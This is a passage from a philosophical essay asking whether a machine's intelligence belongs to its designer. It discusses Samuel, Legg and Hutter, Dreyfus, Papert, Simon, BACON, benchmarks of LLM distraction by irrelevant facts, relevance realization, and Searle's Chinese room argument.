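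This shows that a machine *can* outplay its designer but gives no idea how long it would take. Minsky admired Ashby's treatment of the search problem, but he doubted the value of Ashby's related idea of "ultrastability", which seemed to him little more than a machine's tendency to search until something stops it. He also described an obstacle for any such scheme. Selection needs some variations to be slightly better than others, but in difficult problems a small change often makes either no difference or a huge one, so the search wanders over a flat plateau with nothing to show which way to go.

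A program could improve at checkers by small steps. In his original 1959 paper, Samuel wrote that his program needed eight or ten hours to learn to play better than he did. The program calculated its adjustments rather than making them at random, but as in Ashby's argument, the designer's skill did not limit the machine's. Samuel supplied the rules, a list of features to weigh, and what he called a sense of direction. He chose not to improve the program's play by giving it standard openings.

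Even the simplest kind of learning Samuel tried let the program add something of its own. It stored positions from its games together with the scores it calculated by looking three moves ahead. In a later game, a three-move search might end at one of these stored positions, whose score already reflected three further moves. The program then had the benefit of looking six moves ahead with roughly the computation needed to look three moves ahead.

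The sense of direction was less obvious, and several early attempts at learning had failed without it. A player with two kings against one can nearly always win, so every move the program considered led to a win sooner or later, and it had no reason to choose a move that made progress. Samuel fixed this by lowering a position's score slightly for each move it lay in the future. He also specified in advance that the program should score positions higher when its opponent had fewer pieces. If he had reversed the sign of that term, he wrote, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose, and learning could only have made it better at losing. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that defined the task. The learning procedure would have worked equally well in either direction. If intelligence is skill at reaching a goal, we should expect this, and the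 programmer's choice of sign doesn't diminish the skill.

### A measure with the goal left blank

In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this view into a formula. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measured it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in E.

Here the agent π is any rule that chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so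 the factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit.

If two environments have shortest programs of 10 and 13 bits, the simpler one counts eight times as much as the other. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one gets (8 × 0.9 + 0.1)/8192 = 7.3/8192. An agent with an expected reward of 0.5 in both gets 4.5/8192. Doing well in complicated environments adds to the total, but an agent that neglects simple ones will struggle to make up the loss. People can only approximate the full sum, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The weights also depend on which programming language the measurer chooses.

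The reward defines the goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the environment might give a reward when the whole stack reaches the third peg. V is the same whether a puzzle-maker chose that reward, the machine's programmer did, or nobody did. An agent that evolved to want what it is rewarded for gets the same score as one that a company built to pursue it, provided they act in the same way.

This makes the view precise, but it isn't evidence for it. Legg and Hutter chose a definition that ignores where goals come from, so anybody who thinks the origin matters will reject the definition. The formula also ignores something that Newell and Simon considered essential, because it contains no charge for computing. Block's Aunt Bertha machine would therefore do very well in environments that reward sensible conversation. (François Chollet's rival measure takes account of what the developers built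 in.)

### Calculators and thermostats

A pocket calculator is a difficult case for Newell and Simon's view that the task of intelligence is to avoid search. Suppose it has to give the square root of 2 to eight digits. Trying eight-digit numbers one by one might take up to a hundred million attempts. An ancient method avoids nearly all of them by taking a guess, dividing 2 by it, and averaging the guess and the result to get the next guess. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, 1.4166667, 1.4142157, and 1.4142136, which is correct to eight digits. A calculator that works this way avoids an enormous search in four rounds, so on their view it seems to have done the task of intelligence.

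Most people would say that the intelligence belonged to whoever discovered the method. Newell and Simon's partial answer was that a narrow task hides the need for intelligence because people can foresee all its variations. A calculator's designers, for example, have provided for every square root it can be given. But the same is true, on a smaller scale, of the procedure for AX + B = CX + D, which Newell and Simon did call intelligent. It is hard to separate the two cases on their account without also considering who narrowed the task or how much a solver can do beyond one kind of task.

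A thermostat achieves a stated goal despite variations such as a cold night or an open window. It compares the temperature with the setting and acts to reduce the difference, which is means-ends analysis with one difference to detect and one way to reduce it. If the boiler runs out of fuel, however, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat. The General Problem Solver (GPS), given a suitable description of the house, could make getting fuel a subgoal. GPS can therefore cope with more than the thermostat can, although both work by reducing differences and people set the goals for both.

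Defenders of the view usually reply that intelligence comes in degrees and depends on breadth. On this account, the thermostat has either a minute amount of intelligence or something too narrow to count as intelligence. A similar argument about *general* intelligence appeared in a 2026 *Nature* commentary by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, all at the University of California San Diego. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they said that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic, that people plainly have it, and that any exact threshold between the two would be arbitrary.

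The reply works well if intelligence is measured by results, but it doesn't answer critics like Block, who ask whether the process involves any thought at all. Even a stone scores above zero on Legg and Hutter's measure, because some environments reward doing nothing. That is harmless when ranking systems, but it means that a machine's score doesn't show whether it thinks.

### Intelligence as an "emotional" concept

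Perhaps we deny intelligence to calculators only because we know how they work. In "Intelligence as an emotional concept", the last part of his 1948 report, Turing remarked that our own state of mind affects what we call intelligent. He added that we are also less inclined to call a thing intelligent if its behaviour seems to have little underlying plan. So a clock doesn't impress us, because we can explain and predict it, and neither does the weather, because it seems to have no plan. We are impressed by behaviour that seems to have a purpose and that we couldn't have worked out ourselves.

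Turing followed this with an early version of the imitation game, limited to chess. One player faces two opponents in separate games: a person playing normally and a "paper machine", which is a person with pencil and paper who works out each move by following written rules. Turing said he had tried something like this himself, and that the player might find it quite hard to tell which opponent was which. The person following the rules would know, even though the moves are the same.

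Scholars disagree about what Turing meant by "emotional". Some think he was warning about prejudice. Others think he meant that the response of a suitable observer is part of what "intelligent" means, much as being funny depends on making people laugh. On the second reading, the designer is the wrong person to ask whether a machine is intelligent, not just a poor witness.

Turing's remark explains why people so often stop calling a task intelligent soon after a machine has mastered it, which the designer view leaves unexplained. The task hasn't changed, but people now know one way it can be done. Still, the remark doesn't explain away the whole designer view, because finding out how something works is sometimes a good reason to change one's mind. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made this point in a comment on the Daily Nous article. He argued that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we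 are looking for the best explanation of that behaviour, and we should use everything we know, including the fact that a large team of engineers built the thing. He would more readily infer intelligence in a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

We may stop thinking that a player is intelligent because we discover that its answers came from somewhere else, as when we learn that Jones was relaying the moves of grandmasters, or because we discover how the player itself arrives at them. The first discovery removes the evidence that the player is intelligent. If the second did too, a complete neuroscience would show that nobody has ever been intelligent. Turing's remark is therefore strongest against the designer view where that view dismisses a program such as GPS merely because we can follow its steps. It does not count against Block's verdict on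 the machine that looks up its replies.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply to the *Nature* commentary, Vannacci (2026) thinks that understanding a machine's mechanism does count against calling it intelligent. He objects to treating people and language models as black boxes and judging them by their outputs. We don't yet fully understand how the human mind produces its behaviour, but people built the models and know that they work by statistical prediction of text. He thinks this principle already explains what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish general intelligence, we would need evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

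Applied to people, this standard would make their intelligence depend on gaps in neuroscience. Vannacci avoids this result by treating human intelligence as the natural phenomenon from which we get the concept, but then people are exempt because they are the original example, which has nothing to do with black boxes. The principle also probably explains less than he says. We can know that a model learned to predict text, and therefore what its training rewarded, without knowing how it solves a particular equation, just as we can know that people evolved without knowing how they solve one. Bergen similarly admits, in the university's account of the commentary by Johnson, that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

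### Goals that someone else supplies

Chen and his colleagues argued that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They required breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). Johnson describes three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as winning an olympiad gold medal; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his colleagues held that the best models had already reached the first two levels.

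They accepted that models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted as people do, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But in their view, autonomy is necessary for moral responsibility, not for intelligence. They compared models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers but only when someone asks.

The Oracle is an odd example, because the Greeks believed that the priestess passed on what Apollo told her, which makes her closer to Jones than to a grandmaster. Exam candidates and doctors are better examples. A candidate in a mathematics exam chooses none of the questions, and no examiner takes off marks for that. A doctor doesn't choose her patients' diseases. If solving a problem that someone else chose did not show intelligence, exams could not test intelligence. The exam candidate could have set herself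 a problem on some other day, as a critic may point out, but that is a further ability, and the examiner can mark her answers without knowing whether she has it.

Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thought the authors had dealt with the objection too quickly. He suggested that anything with *general* intelligence must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to novel situations, and pursue them adaptively. The requirement to form new goals is convincing if it means subgoals. GPS forms one whenever a disk is in the way, and a solver that could not do this would be a poor one. It is harder to see why a solver must also have picked its main goal. But in some tasks, such as designing a house, working out what to aim for is a large part of the work, and a machine that starts from a finished specification has not solved the whole problem.

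Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a second reply in *Nature* and a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They objected that language models lack persistent goals and depend extensively on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes. They held the models to the original standards for general intelligence, which they said included autonomous goal-directed behaviour, and cited Legg and Hutter's definition in support. But that definition gives the agent its goals as rewards. It requires the agent to pursue those goals well in many environments but doesn't require it to have chosen them. The objection about evaluation and correction is stronger, because a solver that needs someone else to notice its mistakes is worse at solving problems. A better model could remove that weakness without having its own goals.

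Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discounted the correct proofs that models had found for some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they said these proofs mostly reflected an ability to rapidly search, recombine and iterate over existing techniques. But for Newell and Simon, a solver shows its intelligence by searching, and the test is how well it chooses where to look. On their account, a model that found the right combination of known techniques after a few attempts would deserve a good deal of credit, whoever had posed the problem, while a model that tried every combination until one worked would deserve little.

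Quattrociocchi and colleagues' evidence about process is more useful. In an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a firm judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts anyway. The researchers take this to show that similar behaviour can hide different processes. They are right, and this is a good reason to distrust a test that records only final verdicts. But they found the difference by looking at more of the behaviour, including what the models did when they ought to have been unsure. Someone who judges intelligence by results can also count that overconfidence against the models, since a solver that can't tell when it lacks evidence will make poor choices about what to do next.

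## Dreyfus: people do the intelligent part when they decide what is relevant

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) argued that admirers of the early problem-solving programs had overlooked the programmers' part in preparing the problems. A solver has to separate what is essential in a situation from what is not before there is anything definite to search. The programmers had already done this before the programs began searching, much as an examiner usually gives candidates the facts they need and few others. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight.

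Dreyfus wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Simon had begun their work, and expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). His introduction to a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), extended the argument to machines that learn.

### What people had sorted before the program ran

Dreyfus accepted that GPS could solve a problem once somebody had specified it completely. His main evidence came from exercises in formal logic, in which the solver turned one expression into another using twelve rules. Newell, Simon and Shaw wanted a program that could plan, so they divided the rules into eight they called essential, which made large changes such as shortening "P or P" to "P", and four they called inessential, which made small changes such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program could then ignore the small differences, solve a simplified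 problem, and use the solution as a plan for the full one.

Dreyfus pointed out that the program had no part in this division: "it is not the machine that decides, but Newell, Shaw, and Simon, themselves". He called what they had done "insight", a word he took from the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who used it to mean seeing past the surface of a problem to the structure that matters.

He also compared the steps GPS took with the remarks of a person thinking aloud while working on the same exercises. One rule let the solver go from "A and B" to A alone, or to B alone. The person used both forms at once, while GPS considered them in separate rounds. Later, the person realised that he should have applied another rule to only one side of an expression and went back to correct it. GPS had no equivalent to this correction. Newell and Simon suggested giving the program a little hindsight about its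 past steps. Dreyfus replied that without a way to identify the steps worth rechecking, the program would have to recheck them all.

Dreyfus was right that people did the sorting. In the Tower of Hanoi, the user of GPS also had to supply the ranking that puts the largest disk first. But once somebody has thought of comparing rules by the size of the changes they make, a program could do the comparing, and a later Tower of Hanoi program did generate its own abstractions. Dreyfus thought tidy exercises were misleading here because ordinary life has no fixed set of essential operations to sort out; what is essential depends on what one is trying to do. That may be true, but it is a claim about other problems, and GPS's record on logic exercises can't establish it.

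The search may have needed intelligence too, even though it relied on the programmers' insight. In chess, Dreyfus distinguished "zeroing in" on a promising part of the board from "counting out" the possible moves and replies there. A grandmaster does both, and we don't usually think of her counting out as unintelligent.

### Why more rules would not close the gap

Dreyfus thought that writing rules for picking out what is relevant would fail, partly because there is no end to the facts the rules might have to cover. Someone betting on a horse can usually rely on its age, its jockey and its past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and once in a while such a fact decides the race. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent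 gambler would notice. He thought people keep such facts at the edge of awareness, where they can affect attention without anyone considering them one by one.

In the book, Dreyfus put less weight on the number of facts. He conceded that a machine could derive new facts from old ones, and that better indexing might someday find the right ones quickly. The harder problem was that the same fact can support different conclusions in different situations. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation, had argued that no imaginable program could understand "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. A reader who knows how big pens and boxes are takes "pen" to mean a playpen. But in a James Bond film, someone might whisper the same sentence about a fountain pen with something tiny hidden inside. The usual sizes of pens and boxes are the same, but we draw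 a different conclusion from them.

A machine would therefore have to recognise the situation it is in. If it does this by checking features, such as the temperature, the day of the week or the number of people present, it has to know which ones matter. That depends on a wider situation, which the machine would have to recognise too. For people, Dreyfus thought, the regress ends in what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which we don't identify by its features because we are already living it.

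In 1965, Dreyfus had described the difficulty as a circle. The meaning of each word in a passage depends on the meanings of the others, so a machine that needs definite meanings can't settle one until it has settled the rest. He found the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger can depend on whether there is a forced mate, and that can depend on which pieces are in danger.

A program that sorted the essential from the inessential for itself would run into another regress. It would need a test for what is essential, a higher program would have to supply that test, and so on until a programmer stepped in. On Dreyfus's account, people avoid the regress because they sort by their needs, which are often vague at first. Someone can feel that something is wrong and learn what would put it right only when something does. Nobody could have written that need into a program beforehand as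 a definite goal.

### The body and its needs

Dreyfus mentioned the body's role only in a footnote in the 1965 paper, as a possibility he would not defend, but he made it central to the book. There he held that our bodily needs, directly or indirectly, give us our sense of the task at hand, and so make some things stand out and others fade. A person's interest in a goal continually shapes what she notices, whereas a program checks its table of objectives at fixed points. He used the example of a man who falls in love to show how vague needs become definite. The man did not need that particular woman before he met her, but afterwards he sees himself as having lacked her all along.

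Dreyfus's account of how people come to find some things relevant is plausible, but it doesn't show that relevance can't arise in another way. He quoted the psychologist N. S. Sutherland, who called drives such as hunger and thirst parochial because one could imagine an intelligent system without them. Dreyfus answered by describing how needs organise human experience, which leaves Sutherland's possibility open (and suggests that an alien with other needs would find other things relevant). The connection between bodily needs and a task can also be very remote, as when someone chooses between two rules of logic.

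Dreyfus accepted in 1965 that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, and that a suitable device might one day do what the brain does. But he doubted that a digital computer could do it by applying definite rules to definite facts.

### Papert's reply and Simon's

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied in a long and ill-tempered draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He took some pleasure in reporting that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. More seriously, he objected that the claims about people's "infinite" knowledge were intolerably vague, and thought that anyone who made them precise would end up with something false or trivial. The goldenrod example supports him, since the intelligent gambler would usually miss the allergy too.

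Papert agreed that an intelligent robot would have to tell the essential from the accidental, but he thought this took knowledge, and the early programs had very little. A program might play chess badly because it is a computer or because it lacks knowledge, and Dreyfus could not tell which. It would be fairer to compare programs with people who have about as little knowledge, such as a chess novice or a teenager who has just started proving theorems. According to Papert, the computer wins that comparison.

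Papert answered the argument about circles with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. By the reasoning in the argument about circles, nobody could solve them, because x depends on y and y depends on x. Programs could also handle interpretations that depend on each other. One of Papert's examples was a program by Adolfo Guzman that divided a line drawing into solid objects. Each junction of lines was ambiguous on its own, and the program combined the junctions to interpret the whole scene.

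The equations answer the objection about the circle but not the one about the regress, because somebody has already decided that there are two unknowns and written down the only two facts that bear on them. The point about ignorance is more damaging to Dreyfus's argument because it gives another possible explanation of the failures he had collected. It also leads to the prediction that programs with more knowledge should be better at identifying what is relevant.

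Simon had a different answer in his 1973 paper on ill-structured problems. He thought nobody has to structure the whole problem in advance. Suppose an architect is deciding where to put the stairs, which is a small and fairly definite problem. The work reminds her of a fire regulation, which changes what she has to do next. Simon proposed that a machine could work the same way, alternating between an ordinary problem-solver and a memory that responds to the current state of the work. The machine would face a well-structured problem at each moment, even though the design as a whole was ill structured, so he thought no new kind of process was needed.

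This shows how a problem can acquire its structure gradually, without a programmer sorting everything first. But much depends on the architect's memory, which has to bring up the fire regulation and not the thousands of other things the architect knows. Dreyfus could say that this also requires a judgement of relevance. Simon could reply that a cue can call up a stored item without a search through the whole store, as a word calls up its meaning. That explains how people recall connections that somebody has already made and stored, but not how anyone notices a new one.

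### Kepler's law from a prepared table

BACON, a program that Pat Langley, Simon and colleagues described in *Scientific Discovery* (1987), looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it considered their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it considered their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it announced a law. One of the laws it found was Kepler's third, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to go round (P). With D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years, three planets are enough to show how the search goes:

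| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

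David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected to this in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) because the program had received only the two columns it needed. They doubted that Kepler would have taken years over his discovery if someone had handed him such a table and told him to find a formula. Their complaint is close to Dreyfus's. An experiment by Yulin Qin and Simon lets us check part of it. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), they gave fourteen people the planetary figures without saying what the numbers measured. Four found the law and a fifth came close.

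This result is awkward for both sides. If some ordinary volunteers can do in a laboratory what took Kepler years, then much of his achievement must lie outside the part that BACON reproduced. But most of the volunteers failed, so finding the formula in a prepared table is not trivial. Kepler's history also suggests that finding the formula was hard. He was already trying to relate the planets' periods to their distances in his first book, in 1596, but the rule he proposed there fitted badly. He found the right one in 1618, twenty-two years after he had chosen the right two quantities, though he did a great deal else in between.

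### The dispute over the Structure-Mapping Engine

The 1992 paper also criticised the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program for finding analogies that Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner had described in 1989. In a standard example, the program receives a short list of statements about the solar system and another about the atom. It pairs matching relations, such as "the planet revolves around the sun" and "the electron revolves around the nucleus". It then looks for the largest connected set of pairs in which each object is matched with only one other, and carries over to the second description anything else the first contains about that set. It can discard an irrelevant statement, such as "the sun is hotter than the planet", if nothing connects it to the rest.

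Chalmers, French and Hofstadter thought that people had done the hard part when they wrote the lists. Those people had left out nearly everything known about the sun or the atom and had described both in matching terms. Someone who already sees the atom like that has almost found the analogy. The critics also thought that description and comparison can't be separate stages, because what we compare a thing with affects how we describe it. Their own program, Copycat, built its descriptions while working on problems like "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what should 'iijjkk' change to?" The answer "iijjll" depends on seeing the letters as pairs, and Copycat had to find the pairs itself.

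Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied in *Analogy Just Looks Like High-Level Perception* (1998). They had always meant the engine to be one part of a larger system, and other programs had already produced descriptions for it to compare. They also made the same criticism of Copycat, since its designers had supplied its concepts, such as "successor" and "same", and it worked only with letters.

Both criticisms are fair. Copycat chose among descriptions, but people had chosen the vocabulary, and both programs began with a world that people had prepared. The reply did suggest a test. If the engine had succeeded only because people wrote its descriptions, it should have been of little use with descriptions that a program produced. Andrew Lovett and Forbus later combined the engine with a program that described drawings, and *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (2017) reported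 that the combination did as well on a standard test of visual puzzles as an American adult at the 75th percentile. People still had to redraw the puzzles as separate shapes before the system could start, though this was less help than writing out the relations.

### When machines learn what matters

By the 1990s, many researchers had turned from writing rules to training neural networks. Dreyfus thought this still relied on human insight. When people train a network on examples labeled with the right answers, whoever chooses the examples supplies the intelligence. He told the story of an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees, until somebody noticed that all the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day. Nobody has traced the original experiment, and it may be a legend, but networks do make mistakes of this kind. Dreyfus considered reinforcement learning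 a small step in the right direction, because the feedback can come from the world rather than a teacher. But a feature might matter only in combination with others, and thirty features that are each present or absent can form more than a billion situations, too many for a program to gather statistics on each.

Language models have since learned to resolve sentences like the one about the box in the pen. This counts against Bar-Hillel's prediction and supports Papert's suggestion that the early programs were ignorant. Dreyfus can claim some credit too, since he wrote in 1965 that a computer could understand language only if someone programmed it to learn about the world. The models presumably learned much of what is relevant from human writing, in which people mention some things and leave out others. Children also learn from other people what is worth noticing. So people still help to separate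 the relevant from the irrelevant, but they don't have to do it for each new problem, as the users of GPS did.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this sense of relevance in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by adding irrelevant facts to school mathematics problems. They called the new set GSM-NoOp. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models, and by 17.5% even for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

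Later models did better, though not uniformly. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues, in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), found that adding irrelevant remarks to problems, such as that cats sleep for most of their lives, could roughly triple the error rate of a strong reasoning model. The model rarely made mistakes without the remarks, so it still got most problems right.

Aryo Gema and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), told models that someone has an apple and an orange, added irrelevant details, and asked how many fruits the person has. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted the details. The researchers also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, some models relied less on hours of study and more on habits that predicted grades less well, but giving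 them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. But they show that the weakness was a matter of degree and that training affected it. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Minglai Yang and colleagues trained models on problems full of distractions, and the models coped better even with kinds of problem that their training had not covered. This would be surprising if no digital computer could learn to judge relevance.

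People fail such tests too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told French schoolchildren that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. Of the 97 children, 76 worked out an answer from the numbers. They had probably learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may have learned the same thing. If so, it has a sense of relevance but applies it where it doesn't fit.

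Ignoring one irrelevant sentence is only a tiny part of what Dreyfus had in mind, though. A better test makes the machine find what is relevant in a large amount of material. For example, a programming agent may get a two-line complaint about a fault and thousands of files, and it has to find the few that matter. Nobody sorts the files for it, though people usually supply a check that shows whether the fault is gone. The games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark leave even more to the agent, because they come without instructions.

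### Can relevance be computed at all?

Some biologists and philosophers have restated the argument in a form that no amount of training would answer. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that nobody can list in advance every use of an object such as a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, prop a door or scratch an itch. They concluded that an algorithm can't find genuinely new uses, because it can deal only with possibilities that somebody has already defined. In their view, only organisms can find such uses, so algorithms can't achieve general intelligence.

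Jaeger and colleagues, in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), argued that organisms differ from machines because they must keep producing and repairing their own parts or die, so some things in their surroundings matter to them. An organism then has to turn an ill-defined world into definite problems before there is anything to compute. This argument resembles Dreyfus's appeal to bodily needs, but it applies to bacteria as well as to people.

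Even if nobody can list the uses, an algorithm might still find them, because it doesn't need a list of its results. Natural selection finds traits that help organisms survive, though nobody can list all the traits that might, and a computer can search in the same way, like the chess player that Ashby imagined. John Vervaeke, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had earlier made the comparison with natural selection. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012), he, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards argued that there can be no theory of which things are relevant, but there can be a theory of the process by which a system finds them relevant.

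Such a search has also found a use that nobody had listed. In *The Evolved Radio* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell let an evolutionary program rearrange the connections between real transistors to find a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. Some of the successful circuits had become radio receivers. They used parts of the circuit board as an aerial and picked up a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating an oscillation themselves.

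It matters that the transistors were real, because the program could never have found this solution in a simulation that left out radio waves. Jaeger and his colleagues therefore have a good point about programs that deal only with somebody's model of the world. But a program connected to circuits, instruments or robots is not confined to such a model. Jaeger and his colleagues could also reply that the experimenters chose the goal, and that it made no difference to the circuit whether it oscillated. Both points are true, but neither makes this use of a circuit board any less new.

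## Searle: following a program is not understanding, whoever wrote it

Dreyfus and the biologists who revived his argument asked what a computer can do. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) supposed that a computer could answer questions as well as any person, and argued that it would still understand nothing, because following a program is not enough for understanding.

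### The man in the room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers will say that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a representation of what people know about restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that the machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it. Searle called this position *strong AI* and argued against both claims.

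To test it, he imagined doing the program's job himself. Someone locks him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so he sees only squiggles. He then gets a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. Finally he gets a third batch, and more rules that tell him, also by shape, which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know what the people outside call these things. They call the first batch the script, the second the story and the third the questions. They call the English rules the program, and the symbols he hands back the answers.

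With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English with questions about them, and he answers these equally well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. In the Chinese case, he has everything that a computer running the same program has, so Searle concluded that the computer understands nothing either.

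He later gave the argument a more formal shape. This version follows SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university notes on a later article, with the first premise taken from the 1980 paper:

1. A program is purely formal. It specifies operations on symbols by their shapes alone.
2. Minds have contents. The belief that it is raining is about the rain.
3. Formal rules (syntax) are not enough by themselves to produce content (semantics), and they are not what content consists in.
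4. Therefore, running a program is not enough by itself to produce a mind.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The university notes treat it as a logical truth, because the same formal system can have infinitely many interpretations. Suppose a device takes in two letters, returns *b* if both are *b*, and otherwise returns *a*. If *b* stands for "true" and *a* for "false", the device computes "and". If *b* stands for "false" and *a* for "true", it computes "or". The rule fits both readings equally well. But the example leaves open whether something else about a particular machine, such as its connections with the world or its history, could settle what its symbols mean.

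### Borrowed meaning

*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a belief or a sentence is. The philosopher John Haugeland, whom Searle thanked for discussing the paper, made the distinction between *original* and *derived* intentionality prominent in his introduction to the 1981 collection *Mind Design*. A thought has original intentionality if it is about something without anyone else having to interpret it. Writing and smoke signals have only derived intentionality (Haugeland's word was "derivative"), because their meaning comes from the people who use them.

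Suppose an engineer connects an encyclopedia to a speech synthesizer, and it answers "When did Napoleon die?" with "1821". The answer is about Napoleon because the people who write and read the encyclopedia use that name to refer to him. It is correct and useful, but the encyclopedia doesn't mean anything by it, just as a signpost can help a lost driver without intending to.

Searle thought computers were in the same position. Whatever intentionality they appear to have, he wrote, is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". We talk as if an automatic door *knows* when to open, he thought, because our tools are extensions of our purposes. He was explaining where the symbols get their meaning, not crediting the designer with the machine's intelligence or its answers. He also included the users, and readers could still interpret the encyclopedia if it had formed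 by accident.

### Any program, from any author

Searle said the man in the room could have any formal program you like and would still understand nothing. Near the end of the paper, he wrote that a system could match a native speaker's performance without understanding Chinese "regardless of how it was programmed". His later article, excerpted at the MIT Open Learning Library, makes the reason clearer, since it shows that he was asking about the abstract properties of programs, which can run on any material that can carry them. Two copies of a program have the same formal properties even if a person wrote one and an evolutionary search produced the other.

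We can therefore give the man in the room a modern language model instead of Schank's rules. Following his instructions, he would multiply and add the numbers that training had produced, then look up which symbol to hand out. If the model had a trillion parameters and used them all, he would need about two trillion steps for each word or piece of a word, which would take roughly 63,000 years at one step a second. He would presumably learn no Chinese in that time, so if Searle's argument works against Schank's program, it also works against this one.

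Dreyfus's early criticism depends much more than Searle's on whether people or the program did the work. Dreyfus could object that people had already picked out what matters in a restaurant and put it in the script for Schank's program. That objection would be much weaker if a program learned its own script by watching diners. Searle's objection would still apply in full, because the man in his room could follow either script without understanding it.

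Searle didn't think that being man-made ruled out a mind, either. If people built a machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, he thought it obviously could think, since duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects. He allowed that other materials might also work, and that Martians might have minds with a different chemistry. In his view, intentionality depends on causal powers of the brain, much as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of plants.

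But he never identified those powers. He was confident that stones and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff", although his argument shows at most that *running a program* wouldn't give them a mind. He even agreed that a digital computer can think, if the term covers anything whose behavior some program describes, because it then covers people.

Searle assumed perfect performance, so better performance by newer machines doesn't answer his argument, and a model's silly mistakes don't support it.

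### The system, the robot and other minds

The *systems reply* grants that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises everything and does all the calculations in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't either, because it is only a part of him.

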